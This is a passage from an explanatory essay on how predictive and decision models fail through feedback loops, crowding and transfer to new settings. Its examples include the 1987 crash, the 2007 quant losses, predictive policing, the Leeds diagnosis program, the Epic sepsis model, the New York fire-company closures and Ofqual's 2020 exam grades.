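Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, thought the effect was tiny. They pointed out that the insurers had sold only 0.2% of the value of American shares on October 19, and asked how that could lower prices by 20%. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2013) calculated an answer in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*. They used over 400,000 trades in individual shares, made when institutions moved money between managers, to estimate how far an order of a given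 size moves a price, then scaled the estimate up to the whole market. In their theory, a day in a busy market is equivalent to many days in a quieter one. Selling a given fraction of a day's volume in index futures is therefore like selling that fraction of a single company's volume for many days running, and has a correspondingly larger effect on the price.

| Episode | Actual fall | Fall predicted from the sales |
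|---|---|---|
| Crash of 1929 | 25% | 46% |
| Crash of October 1987 | 32% | 17% |
| Large futures sale three days after the 1987 crash | 22% | 6% |
| Société Générale's sales, January 2008 | 9% | 11% |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | 5% | 0.6% |

If the sales caused 17 points of a 32-point fall, *k* was about 0.5. Under the conventional assumption about how sales affect prices, they would have caused a fall of only 0.6%, making *k* 0.02. The theory is far from precise, since its 1929 prediction is nearly twice the actual fall and its 2010 prediction is about an eighth of it. But it shows that a sale of a small fraction of all shares could be large relative to the number of people ready to buy that day.

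Another objection is that markets outside America fell too. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, found that 19 of 23 national markets fell by more than 20% that month. The American market had the fifth smallest fall in local currency, and markets with computer-directed trading tended to fall less. Portfolio insurance in New York and Chicago can't have been the main cause of all these falls unless the other markets were following America's. They may have been to some extent, because American prices had been falling since the Wednesday before the crash, and the Brady commission thought other markets usually followed them. But some Asian markets began their steep falls on Monday before New York opened.

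Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, doubted that the programs had changed behaviour much, because investors had always sold after losses. In his survey just after the crash, 10.2% of institutions had some policy of selling when prices fell, but only 5.5% used portfolio insurance. Some of the insured funds would presumably have sold anyway. But percentages of institutions are a poor guide to the amounts of money involved, and Shiller acknowledged that the publicity for portfolio insurance might have made such selling more common.

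The regulators also disagreed. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) recounts that the Securities and Exchange Commission thought the insurers' sales had done damage in several ways, while the acting head of the futures regulator said trading records did not fit a downward spiral. The events of Tuesday, October 20, are some evidence against his view. When the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped futures trading at 12:15, most insurers could no longer sell, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. Futures trading resumed just after one o'clock, the insurers started selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. But the halt also took very low futures prices off traders' screens, which may have calmed buyers of shares, so the pause in the insurers' selling may not fully explain the rise. The insurers probably made the American crash considerably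 worse, but something else was pushing down markets worldwide.

The insured funds themselves mostly stayed above their promised floor, though many did worse than they had expected, according to *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* (Rubinstein, 1988). The strategy assumes that trading is cheap and that prices move in small steps, so that the fund can sell on the way down, but neither was true that Monday. In the example above, a sudden fall of 23% leaves the fund with $77 million, which is still above its floor, but a sudden fall of more than a third would take it below.

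The commission recommended trading halts coordinated across markets, and exchanges introduced them in 1988. A halt gives buyers time to appear, but the expectation of one can also cause earlier selling. Carlson reports that on October 19, rumours that the New York exchange might close led traders to sell while they still could.

### Copied positions in 1998 and 2007

Funds can also crowd into the same positions without following a common selling rule. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund, used models to find bonds that were cheap or expensive relative to similar ones, and traded mostly with borrowed money. Its success led other firms to take many of the same positions. After Russia defaulted in August 1998, firms that needed cash sold those positions, and prices moved against everyone who still held them. LTCM lost over $4 billion, and banks took it over in a rescue arranged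 by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The fund's records from calmer years did not show how its positions would perform once rivals held them too.

Something similar seems to have happened to computer-run share funds in the week of August 6, 2007. These funds bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so a general rise or fall in the market would hardly affect them. Several of the most successful lost between 5% and 30% within days. The market as a whole was fairly quiet on Tuesday and Wednesday, when the losses were already severe.

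The funds would not disclose their trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys the previous day's losers and bets against the winners. With *N* shares, the amount held in share *i* is

*w*ᵢ = −(*R*ᵢ − *R*ₘ) / *N*

where *R*ᵢ is the share's return the day before and *R*ₘ the average return of all the shares. A share that beat the average by 2% gets a negative holding, twice as large as that of a share that beat it by 1%. The holdings add up to zero. The strategy makes money if prices tend to bounce back.

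In 1995 this strategy would have earned 1.38% a day before trading costs. By 2007 it would have earned only 0.13%, partly because so many funds were doing the same thing. Funds that wanted to keep their returns up had to borrow more. On August 7, 8 and 9, 2007, the simulated strategy lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86%, a total of 6.85%. If its daily returns had been independent and as variable as in 2006, this would have been a loss of 7.6 standard deviations, which should never happen. A firm with positions worth eight times its capital would have lost four times as much as the simulation, or about 27% of its capital. On Friday, August 10, the strategy gained 5.92%.

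Khandani and Lo argue that at least one large fund sold its shares in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. This lowered the prices of the shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had bet against. Those funds lost money and cut their positions too, which pushed prices further in the same directions. Friday's rebound is the best evidence for this. If the funds' models had been wrong about what the shares were worth, there would have been no reason for prices to return. Funds that had cut their positions by then missed part of the recovery.

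In a follow-up with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades in 1,500 companies. They date the start of the selling to July and find a short burst on August 1 and a longer one on the morning of August 6. They also add a second cause. From August 8, firms that normally bought from anxious sellers appear to have withdrawn, so each sale moved prices further. In both papers they call their explanation tentative because all their evidence is indirect. The explanation fits the pattern of prices very well, but no one has published the funds' positions, and the fund that supposedly sold first has never been identified.

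More recent research suggests that borrowing generally makes such episodes worse. In *Leveraged Speculators and Asset Prices*, Jiang (2024) used regulatory filings to measure American hedge funds' borrowing, and reports that it can make crashes in share prices more likely and more severe.

### Police patrols that produce their own data

Crowding requires many users, but a single user can mislead itself if its decisions determine which data it collects. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender, which only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. Predictive policing software, which uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol, can have the same problem. If officers record crime mainly where they patrol, the software's suggestions affect the records it will use next.

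Ensign and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn of coloured balls. The urn starts with one ball for each of two areas. Every day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the patrol to the area it stands for. If the patrol finds a crime, another ball for that area goes into the urn. So the more crimes the police have recorded in an area, the more often they return.

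If the two areas have exactly the same crime rate, the share of balls for area A eventually settles at a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. There is a 50% chance that one of the two areas ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. Starting with more records reduces this randomness but doesn't remove any bias in them. If the urn starts with 200 balls for A and 100 for B because of past policing, A will on average keep two-thirds of the patrols forever, even though the crime rates are equal.

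If crime in A is slightly higher, the result is more extreme, and A's share of the patrols tends towards 100%. Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction, which is to add a ball less often for an area that already gets many patrols. Let *p* be A's share of the balls. After finding a crime in A, the police add a ball with probability 1 − *p*, and after finding one in B, with probability *p*. If the crime rates are *a* and *b*, the chances of adding a ball on a given day are

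A: *p* × *a* × (1 − *p*)  B: (1 − *p*) × *b* × *p*

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for both, so the urn gains balls in the ratio *a* to *b*, and patrols end up distributed in proportion to crime.

The simple model makes two strong assumptions, that patrols do not deter crime and that the police learn of crimes only by being there. But victims report many crimes, particularly burglaries and car thefts, wherever the patrols are. PredPol, which sold such software to American police forces, said it relied on reported crimes and left out drug offences, whose records depend much more on where officers look. Victims' reports weaken the feedback loop, although people in some neighbourhoods are less willing to call the police than people in others.

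Evidence from real police forces is limited and mixed. Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated the use of PredPol's published method on drug crimes recorded in Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. PredPol said it avoided this kind of data. Brantingham and colleagues (2018), two of whom had helped to found PredPol, reported a randomised trial in Los Angeles. The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between days when software chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. But the analysts also used police records, so the trial can't rule out a feedback loop that affects both methods.

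The news outlet The Markup (2023) compared 23,631 of the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with reported crimes, and fewer than 100 matched. The police there said they had hardly used the software, and predictions that officers ignore can't create a feedback loop. The urn model correctly describes what happens under its assumptions, but the size of the effect in a real city depends on how much of the data comes from patrols and how closely officers follow the software's suggestions. Few police forces have published either figure.

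### When refitting helps

When a model has changed its own data, the natural response is to refit the model to the new data. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this succeeds in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write the data distribution as *D*(θ), where θ represents the model's adjustable numbers, because the data depend on which model is in use, whereas in ordinary machine learning the distribution is fixed.

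Pagan and colleagues mention a case that shows the idea. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Suppose that 5% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank added nothing for risk, and that each point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual rate:

actual default rate = 5% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

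The bank's first model predicts 5%. It charges accordingly, and 7.5% default. It refits the model to predict 7.5%, and 8.75% default. The numbers approach 10%, where the prediction and the outcome finally agree. A model like this, which refitting on the data it produces would leave unchanged, is called performatively stable. Formally, θ* is stable if it minimises the average error ℓ on its own data:

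θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over data *z* from *D*(θ*)

Repeated refitting converges to a stable model if the data do not react too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues measure the reaction with a number ε, the most that the data distribution can move when θ moves by one unit. They also need the error to be a smooth, bowl-shaped function of θ. If γ is the least curvature of the bowl and β limits how fast its slope can change as the data or θ change, the condition is

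ε < γ / β

In the bank example, squared error makes γ and β equal, and ε is 0.5, so refitting converges. If each point of predicted risk instead added 1.2 points of defaults, the predictions would go from 5% to 11%, 18% and 27%, and never settle. Portfolio insurance has the same threshold, with a limited fall when *k* is below 1 and a collapse when it is above 1.

A stable model can still be a bad one to use. When it predicts a 10% default rate, the bank's model is perfectly calibrated and would pass every check of predictions against outcomes. Yet half of those defaults happen only because the bank charges a higher rate to cover the predicted risk. The bank could discover this only by offering the basic rate to some randomly chosen borrowers and seeing how many default. That would cost money, and a manager whose model is well calibrated has little reason to suggest it.

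### Do shared language models cause crowding?

The funds of 2007 wrote their own programs, but companies that use language models often pay for access to the same few. Developers also train different models on much of the same text. For both reasons, companies that use language models are likely to encounter similar mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more, but the most accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different developers. Some of this agreement is due to the questions, because some wrong answers mislead people as well. A bank that uses another developer's model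 for its second check of loan files can't assume that the two checks are independent.

Experiments with simulated traders seem more reassuring at first sight. Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists at the Federal Reserve, repeated a classic laboratory study of herding with language models in place of people. Each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own hints and followed the crowd less than people had, although they did herd when prompted to maximise profit.

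The experiment doesn't test the kind of crowding that hurt the funds in 2007. Those funds arrived at similar positions by analysing the same prices with similar methods, and did not need to watch and imitate each other. Traders in the experiment received different hints, whereas a thousand copies of a language model reading the same news story all receive the same one. A better test would give many copies the same news and measure how far their combined orders move the price.

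The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make trading more correlated. The Bank of England's financial policy committee made a similar point in April 2025. Regulators have not been able to measure this risk, and in October 2025 the board found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI.

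Better figures would help, but the 1987 crash suggests they would not be enough. Kyle and Obizhaeva note that accurate estimates of how much portfolio insurers might sell were public months before the crash. A week before it, the *Wall Street Journal* reported critics' fears that portfolio insurance could turn a decline into a rout. Investors disagreed about how the sales would affect prices, and most kept their shares.

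## Uniform rules and models applied to different places

A model can fail simply because people use it somewhere its data did not come from, even if nothing has changed since it was built and nobody reacts to it. The general argument is older than the models. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners can never have much of the knowledge an economy depends on, because it concerns particular times and places. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. No statistical office could learn about the spare space before a ship left. He added that statisticians produce their totals by ignoring small differences between things, and that these differences may matter a great deal to a particular decision.

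In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how officials in late 18th-century Prussia and Saxony counted trees by size to estimate how much timber, and so how much revenue, their forests would yield. Foresters later replanted whole forests to make the counting easier, often with only Norway spruce in straight rows. The first generation of spruce grew well, partly on soil that the old mixed forest had enriched. In the second generation, output fell by 20 to 30% in some places. The officials' tables had left out the undergrowth, dead wood and insects that had kept the soil fertile.

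Scott's book also contains good evidence for uniform rules. Before the French Revolution, units of measurement differed between districts, and local lords exploited this. A lord who was owed a basket of grain could use a bigger basket, or insist that tenants heap it. In 1789 many French people petitioned for a single set of measures.

Uniform rules can also make trained professionals more consistent. Federal sentencing guidelines took effect in the United States in 1987, after complaints that similar offenders received very different sentences. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) found a modest improvement. The sentences of two typical judges differed by 4.9 months on average before the guidelines and by 3.9 months afterwards. A central rule is most likely to help where it leaves out little that matters, or where local people would have used the missing facts badly. Checking whether either condition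 holds requires tests in more than one place, and medicine has done more of these than most fields.

### The Leeds abdominal pain program

The Leeds program did extremely well in its first test. Over 11 months in 1971, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues followed 304 patients who came to one surgical unit in Leeds with sudden abdominal pain. A registrar, a surgeon some years into training, examined each patient. The program used the registrar's findings to calculate the probability of each of seven conditions, including "non-specific" pain with no apparent cause. The researchers did not show these results to the doctors treating the patients.

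The program's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 91.8% of cases. The most senior doctor to see the patient was right in 79.6%, despite often arriving hours later, when the signs were clearer. The program identified 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis. It wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with non-specific pain, while the senior doctors did so in 27.

De Dombal's team had prepared carefully. According to Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, they checked whether different doctors recorded findings in the same way, and left out findings that doctors interpreted differently. They took the program's probabilities from data on real patients. When they tried doctors' estimates instead, the program became significantly less accurate.

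Other hospitals then tried the program. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, studied 16,737 patients at eight British centres, some seen before the program was introduced and some after. The first doctor to see a patient made the correct diagnosis 45.6% of the time before and 65.3% after. The share of patients with appendicitis whose appendix had burst before surgery fell by about half. The death rate fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

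The results in Scotland were much worse, according to *How accurate is computer-aided diagnosis?* (1989).

| Test | Cases run | Program right | Doctors right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, 1971 | 304 | 91.8% | 79.6% (most senior doctor) |
| Eight British centres | 5,739 | 68.2% | 45.6% before, 65.3% after (first doctor) |
| Three Scottish hospitals | 6,962 | 48–59% | 65% |

A program that is right 68% of the time can help junior doctors who are right 46% of the time, but is little help to doctors who are right 65% of the time. Its usefulness therefore depends on the local doctors as well as the local patients.

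Part of the benefit at the eight centres came from the standard form on which doctors had to record their findings. At four centres, Adams and colleagues compared doctors who had only the form with others who also had the program. The form alone raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, and the form and program together raised it to 64.8%. More than half of the gain thus came from the form, which reminded doctors what to ask. Sutton, who also ran the Scottish tests, concluded in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989) that future work should concentrate on forms and on feedback to doctors, and leave the computer out. A hospital could indeed have had the first 11 points without buying anything, but his conclusion goes too far, because the further eight points are worth having if they are real.

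### Four reasons a program may not transfer

The simplest reason is a different base rate. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a disease after a new finding:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common a finding is among people with the disease, divided by how common it is among people without it. Suppose 80% of patients with appendicitis have a certain kind of tenderness, and 20% of other patients do, so the ratio is 4. In a hospital where 30% of patients with abdominal pain have appendicitis, the odds before the examination are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Finding the tenderness multiplies them by 4, to 1.71, which is a probability of 63%. In a hospital where only 10% of these patients have appendicitis, the same tenderness gives a probability of 31%. A surgeon might operate on the first patient and keep the second under observation.

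The real rates differed by about this much. In the 1971 test, 28% of the patients had appendicitis, because other doctors had already sent many milder cases home. Some of the eight later centres used the program in the emergency department, where patients had not yet been sorted this way, and only about 12% of all the patients in the "before" period had appendicitis. Hasman also names referral policy as a reason the program's advice varied in quality. The hospital can easily correct for the difference by changing the prior probability from 30% to 10% and leaving the likelihood ratios alone.

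That repair doesn't help if doctors define a finding differently. Suppose doctors at a second hospital record "tenderness" more readily, in 90% of patients with appendicitis and 45% of the others. The ratio there is 2, but the program still uses 4. The program treats findings as independent and multiplies their ratios, so the errors multiply too. With three such findings and a base rate of 10%, it would give an 88% chance of appendicitis instead of the correct 47%. Hasman reports that doctors in different places did interpret the terms differently, and warns that this could make the program dangerous.

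Case mix, the range of illnesses and stages of illness among the patients, can also change the likelihood ratios. A sign that distinguishes appendicitis from harmless pain may not distinguish it from a gynaecological disorder. In Leeds, fewer than 3% of patients had a condition outside the program's list. A hospital with more such patients would get more wrong answers whatever base rates it entered. Attempts to add gynaecological disorders and other conditions made the program less accurate.

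Adams and colleagues favoured a fourth explanation, training. Registrars had examined the patients in 1971, while the later studies relied on more junior doctors, whose findings were presumably less reliable. Those doctors would need teaching, which no change to the program can replace. The published results don't show how much each cause contributed to the fall. The program's data had also changed, and by 1986 it compared patients with 6,000 others from 13 countries.

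Problems other than inaccuracy also limited the use of these systems. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993) describes a trial in seven health districts in north-west England. After a year, only two districts still used the system routinely. The reasons included senior doctors who didn't support it and a shortage of clerical help.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model, whose alerts rose sharply in the first COVID-19 wave, was adopted much more widely than the Leeds program. Epic built the first version from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet.

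Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reported that 60% of the patients the model missed still got antibiotics in time. A hospital buys such a system to catch patients with sepsis who have not had timely antibiotics. The model flagged 183 of these patients, who made up 7% of all sepsis cases.

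*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports Epic's reply. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital has to tune the model before using it. It added that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. The low threshold does help explain the false alarms, but a higher one would have missed even more than 67% of the cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

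Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave a better defence of Epic. He says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to federal health agencies' and counted only scores from before the onset. When they also included scores from the three hours after it, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then many doctors had started treatment, and the model used antibiotic orders as an input. The gap between 0.83 and 0.63 therefore had a lot to do with what Epic had measured, so it is weak evidence that Michigan's patients were unusual.

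A study of nine hospitals in one network provides stronger evidence that place matters. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Epic sepsis model's AUC at these hospitals ranged from 0.54, hardly better than guessing, to 0.72. According to Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very ill. These are differences in case mix. At all nine hospitals, the AUC was below Epic's range.

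In 2022 Epic released a revised sepsis model that no longer relies on billing codes and that hospitals can refit to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had refitted it. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

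| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The revised model did better at every site than the old one, which ran in the background on the same patients and had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. But even though Michigan and Emory had both refitted the model, Michigan would have missed many patients whom its own threshold of 14 catches if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37. Most alerts were still false. The figures also leave out up to 30% of a system's sepsis patients, who fell ill within the first hour and before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable.

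The alerts may also have affected which patients were recorded as having sepsis. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis did not become more common after the switch, which is reassuring, although the old model had already been sending alerts.

A model's measured accuracy still depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared one set of scores from a refitted model, covering 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals, with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. The patients and the model were the same each time, yet the AUC varied nearly as much as it did between Wong and colleagues'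 four systems. A hospital that compares its own AUC with a vendor's learns little unless both used the same definition.

### Fire companies in New York

In New York, one measure misled people about different neighbourhoods of the same city. The number of fire alarms there rose steeply in the 1960s, and in 1968 the fire department asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute best known for military studies, how to deploy its engines. RAND's analysts found that the average distance from a fire to the nearest company follows a simple law:

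average distance = *c* √(*A* / *N*)

*A* is the area of a district, *N* the number of companies available in it, and *c* a constant that depends on the street pattern. To turn distance into time, they had firefighters time real runs. On a short run, the engine is speeding up or slowing down all the way. If its acceleration is *a* and its cruising speed *v*, a run of distance *D* takes

2√(*D*/*a*) if *D* is at most *v*²/*a*, and *v*/*a* + *D*/*v* if it is longer

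In November 1972 the city used RAND's analysis to close six fire companies and move seven others. The square-root law explains why districts with many companies looked like the best places to cut. If *c* is 0.6 and two districts each cover four square miles, closing one of 16 companies in the first lengthens the average trip by 0.01 miles, while closing one of four in the second lengthens it by 0.09 miles.

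But the city had put many companies in some districts because those districts had many fires. If 12 of the 16 companies are out at other fires, only four are available, and losing one of those also adds 0.09 miles. RAND's analysts understood this and had models that allowed for busy companies. Critics objected that the model for comparing firehouse sites still measured travel as if every company were in its firehouse. By that measure, a second company in the same firehouse has no value, because it never shortens a trip.

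Rodrick and Deborah Wallace, who studied fires and public health in the city, went further and argued that travel time was the wrong thing to measure. A minute's delay does more harm in a crowded old tenement than in a modern building, and travel time does not reflect how many firefighters a blaze needs. *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998), their book, traces a chain of events from the closures to burnt-out blocks, then to displaced families crowding into nearby districts and more fires, and eventually to the spread of tuberculosis and AIDS.

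The modellers defended their work in the journal *Management Science* in 1980 and again in 2012. They argued that the city decided how much to save, and the models helped it find the cuts that would lengthen travel least. Politics also affected the choice of cuts. The journalist Joe Flood reports in *The Fires* (2010) that officials passed over some closures in better-off areas whose residents had influence.

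The most damaging claims against the models are hard to support. Six closures among several hundred companies can't explain the destruction of much of the South Bronx, where fires had been increasing for years and landlords were abandoning or burning their buildings. Many of the cuts the Wallaces' argument depends on came later, especially during the city's 1975 financial crisis. To isolate the effect of the closures, researchers would have to compare similar blocks that did and did not lose a company, which is difficult because the city made many of its cuts where the housing was already failing. Still, the modellers share responsibility with the politicians. The budget determined how many companies to close, but the travel-time analysis made closing them in the busiest districts seem nearly harmless.

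### England's exam grades in 2020

When the COVID-19 pandemic closed English schools in 2020, the exam regulator, Ofqual, had to grade students who had sat no exams. A-levels, taken at 18, decide who goes to which university. Ministers wanted national results close to those of earlier years. Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would probably have got and for a ranking of the students in each subject. For most classes, it did not use the teachers' grades. It used the school's past results to work out how many of each grade to award, and the ranking to decide which students got them.

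For each school, subject and grade, the share of students who would get the grade was

share = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

*C* is the share of the school's students who got that grade in previous years. The terms *q* and *p* adjust for ability. Ofqual used results from the exams taken at 16 to calculate the share of this year's students expected to get the grade (*q*) and the same share for the earlier students (*p*). The term *r* is the fraction of this year's students whose results at 16 were available. Ofqual awarded the grades in order of the teachers' ranking.

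Suppose 25 students take maths at a school where nobody has recently got an A*, the top grade. This year's group is slightly stronger, with *q* at 4% and *p* at 3%, and *r* is 1. The calculated A* share is 1%, or a quarter of a student, so nobody gets an A*. Even a brilliant student with perfect earlier results misses out, because those results count only towards the group's average.

Ofqual's formula was unsuitable for small groups, where a school's past results are mostly chance. For groups of about five students or fewer, Ofqual used only the teachers' grades, and for groups of up to about 15 it gave those grades some weight. Teachers had graded generously, so students in small groups did better. Private schools have more small classes and offer more subjects that few students take. The share of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before, compared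 with 2.0 points at comprehensive schools and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges, which teach large groups.

The A-level results that Ofqual published on August 13 were lower than the teachers' grades in 39% of cases. Strong students at schools with weak records had the most to lose, as did students at schools that had recently improved. The share of students with a C or better was 10.4 percentage points lower in the published grades than in the teachers' grades for the poorest group, and 8.3 points lower for the richest, though this could also be because poorer students' teachers graded more generously. After protests, the government abandoned the calculated grades on August 17 and let students have their teachers' grades if these were higher.

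The teachers' grades also had faults. The share of A and A* grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to 38%. The economist Gill Wyness (2016) found that in ordinary years only 16% of university applicants got the results their teachers had predicted, and 75% got worse ones. Schools are unlikely to have been equally generous, so students with strict teachers lost out under the replacement too. Ofqual's method gave the right grade roughly 60% of the time when tested on 2019's students, even though the test used rankings from real exam marks, which are better than any that teachers could supply.

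An ordinary exam is also a uniform national rule, and most people accept it because it depends on the student's own work. The 2020 formula replaced that work with the past results of other students at the same school. It kept the national totals steady, as ministers had wanted, but used far too little information to be fair to individuals.

### Does local adjustment work?

Most advice to hospitals now is to test a model locally and adjust it. Recalibration can correct for a different base rate, but it leaves patients ranked in the same order and so can't change the AUC. At the hospital where the original Epic model had an AUC of 0.54, recalibration would have made the average predicted risk accurate, but the model would still have had almost no ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Refitting the weights can improve the ranking, but it requires much more data.

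The results for Epic's revised model are weaker evidence that refitting helps than they seem. All four systems in Wong and colleagues' study had refitted the model, so the study can't show how much refitting contributed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard version, without local changes, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. That version's AUC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the refitted versions, so much of the improvement over the original model probably comes from the new design and definition. Researchers would need to run both versions on the same patients to measure the effect of refitting.

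That figure of 0.86 is also raised by the way it was calculated, which is common to most studies of the model. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. When they instead tested at each hour of the stay whether current scores identified patients who would develop sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 over eight hours for their refitted model, but they pooled scores from all stages of a stay. Because sepsis is most common soon after arrival, a model may achieve a higher pooled AUC by giving new arrivals higher scores. The difference between 0.62 and 0.84 therefore does not fairly measure the effect of refitting.

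Some models perform well at new sites without any of this. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University, had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.96 at four sites in a community health system. Another Epic product, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, had a pooled AUC of 0.79 in Patel and colleagues' review, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80. One likely reason is that hospitals can identify a death or a transfer much more consistently than a case of sepsis. Even so, the model's AUC at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

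A model can perform poorly when it is used in another country. A sepsis model built from American intensive care records had an AUC of only 0.67 when researchers applied it to 40,132 admissions in Berlin. Language models may have an advantage because users can describe local conditions to them in words. Korom and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, after adapting its instructions to local guidelines and diseases. Reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. The trial did not include a group with an unadapted version, so the effect of the local instructions is unknown.

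For small hospitals, checking a model is much easier than refitting it. A hospital with 5,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 3% has 150 cases a year. If the model catches 60% of them, that estimate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect a model that misses two-thirds of cases. But 150 cases are far too few to refit a model with dozens of inputs. Dutta and colleagues' hospitals used about 250,000 visits to do that.

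Epic now agrees that hospitals should test its models locally. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the company responded to Patel and colleagues' review by saying that it advises customers to do this and that most of the studies concerned its older models. But by Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original sepsis model, while 95 used the revised version. In a national survey that Nong and colleagues published in 2025, only 61% of American hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients, and financially stronger hospitals were more likely to have done so.

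## Wrong targets and over-optimistic optimisation

When a hospital tests a model on its own patients, it learns how well the model predicts the outcome its builders chose, but not whether they chose the right outcome. No database records how ill a patient really is or how good an employee will be, so builders use a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The first Epic sepsis model, for example, predicted which patients hospitals would bill for sepsis. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, observe that research on optimisation mostly takes such measurements for granted and concentrates on solving the resulting problem. A program that plans bus services may represent a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level.

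Even a program with the right target can disappoint its users, because the option that looks best tends to be one whose value has been overestimated.

### Health costs in place of health needs

American hospitals and insurers run schemes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial software scores patients to find those who need one most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one widely used product gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% for extra help, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

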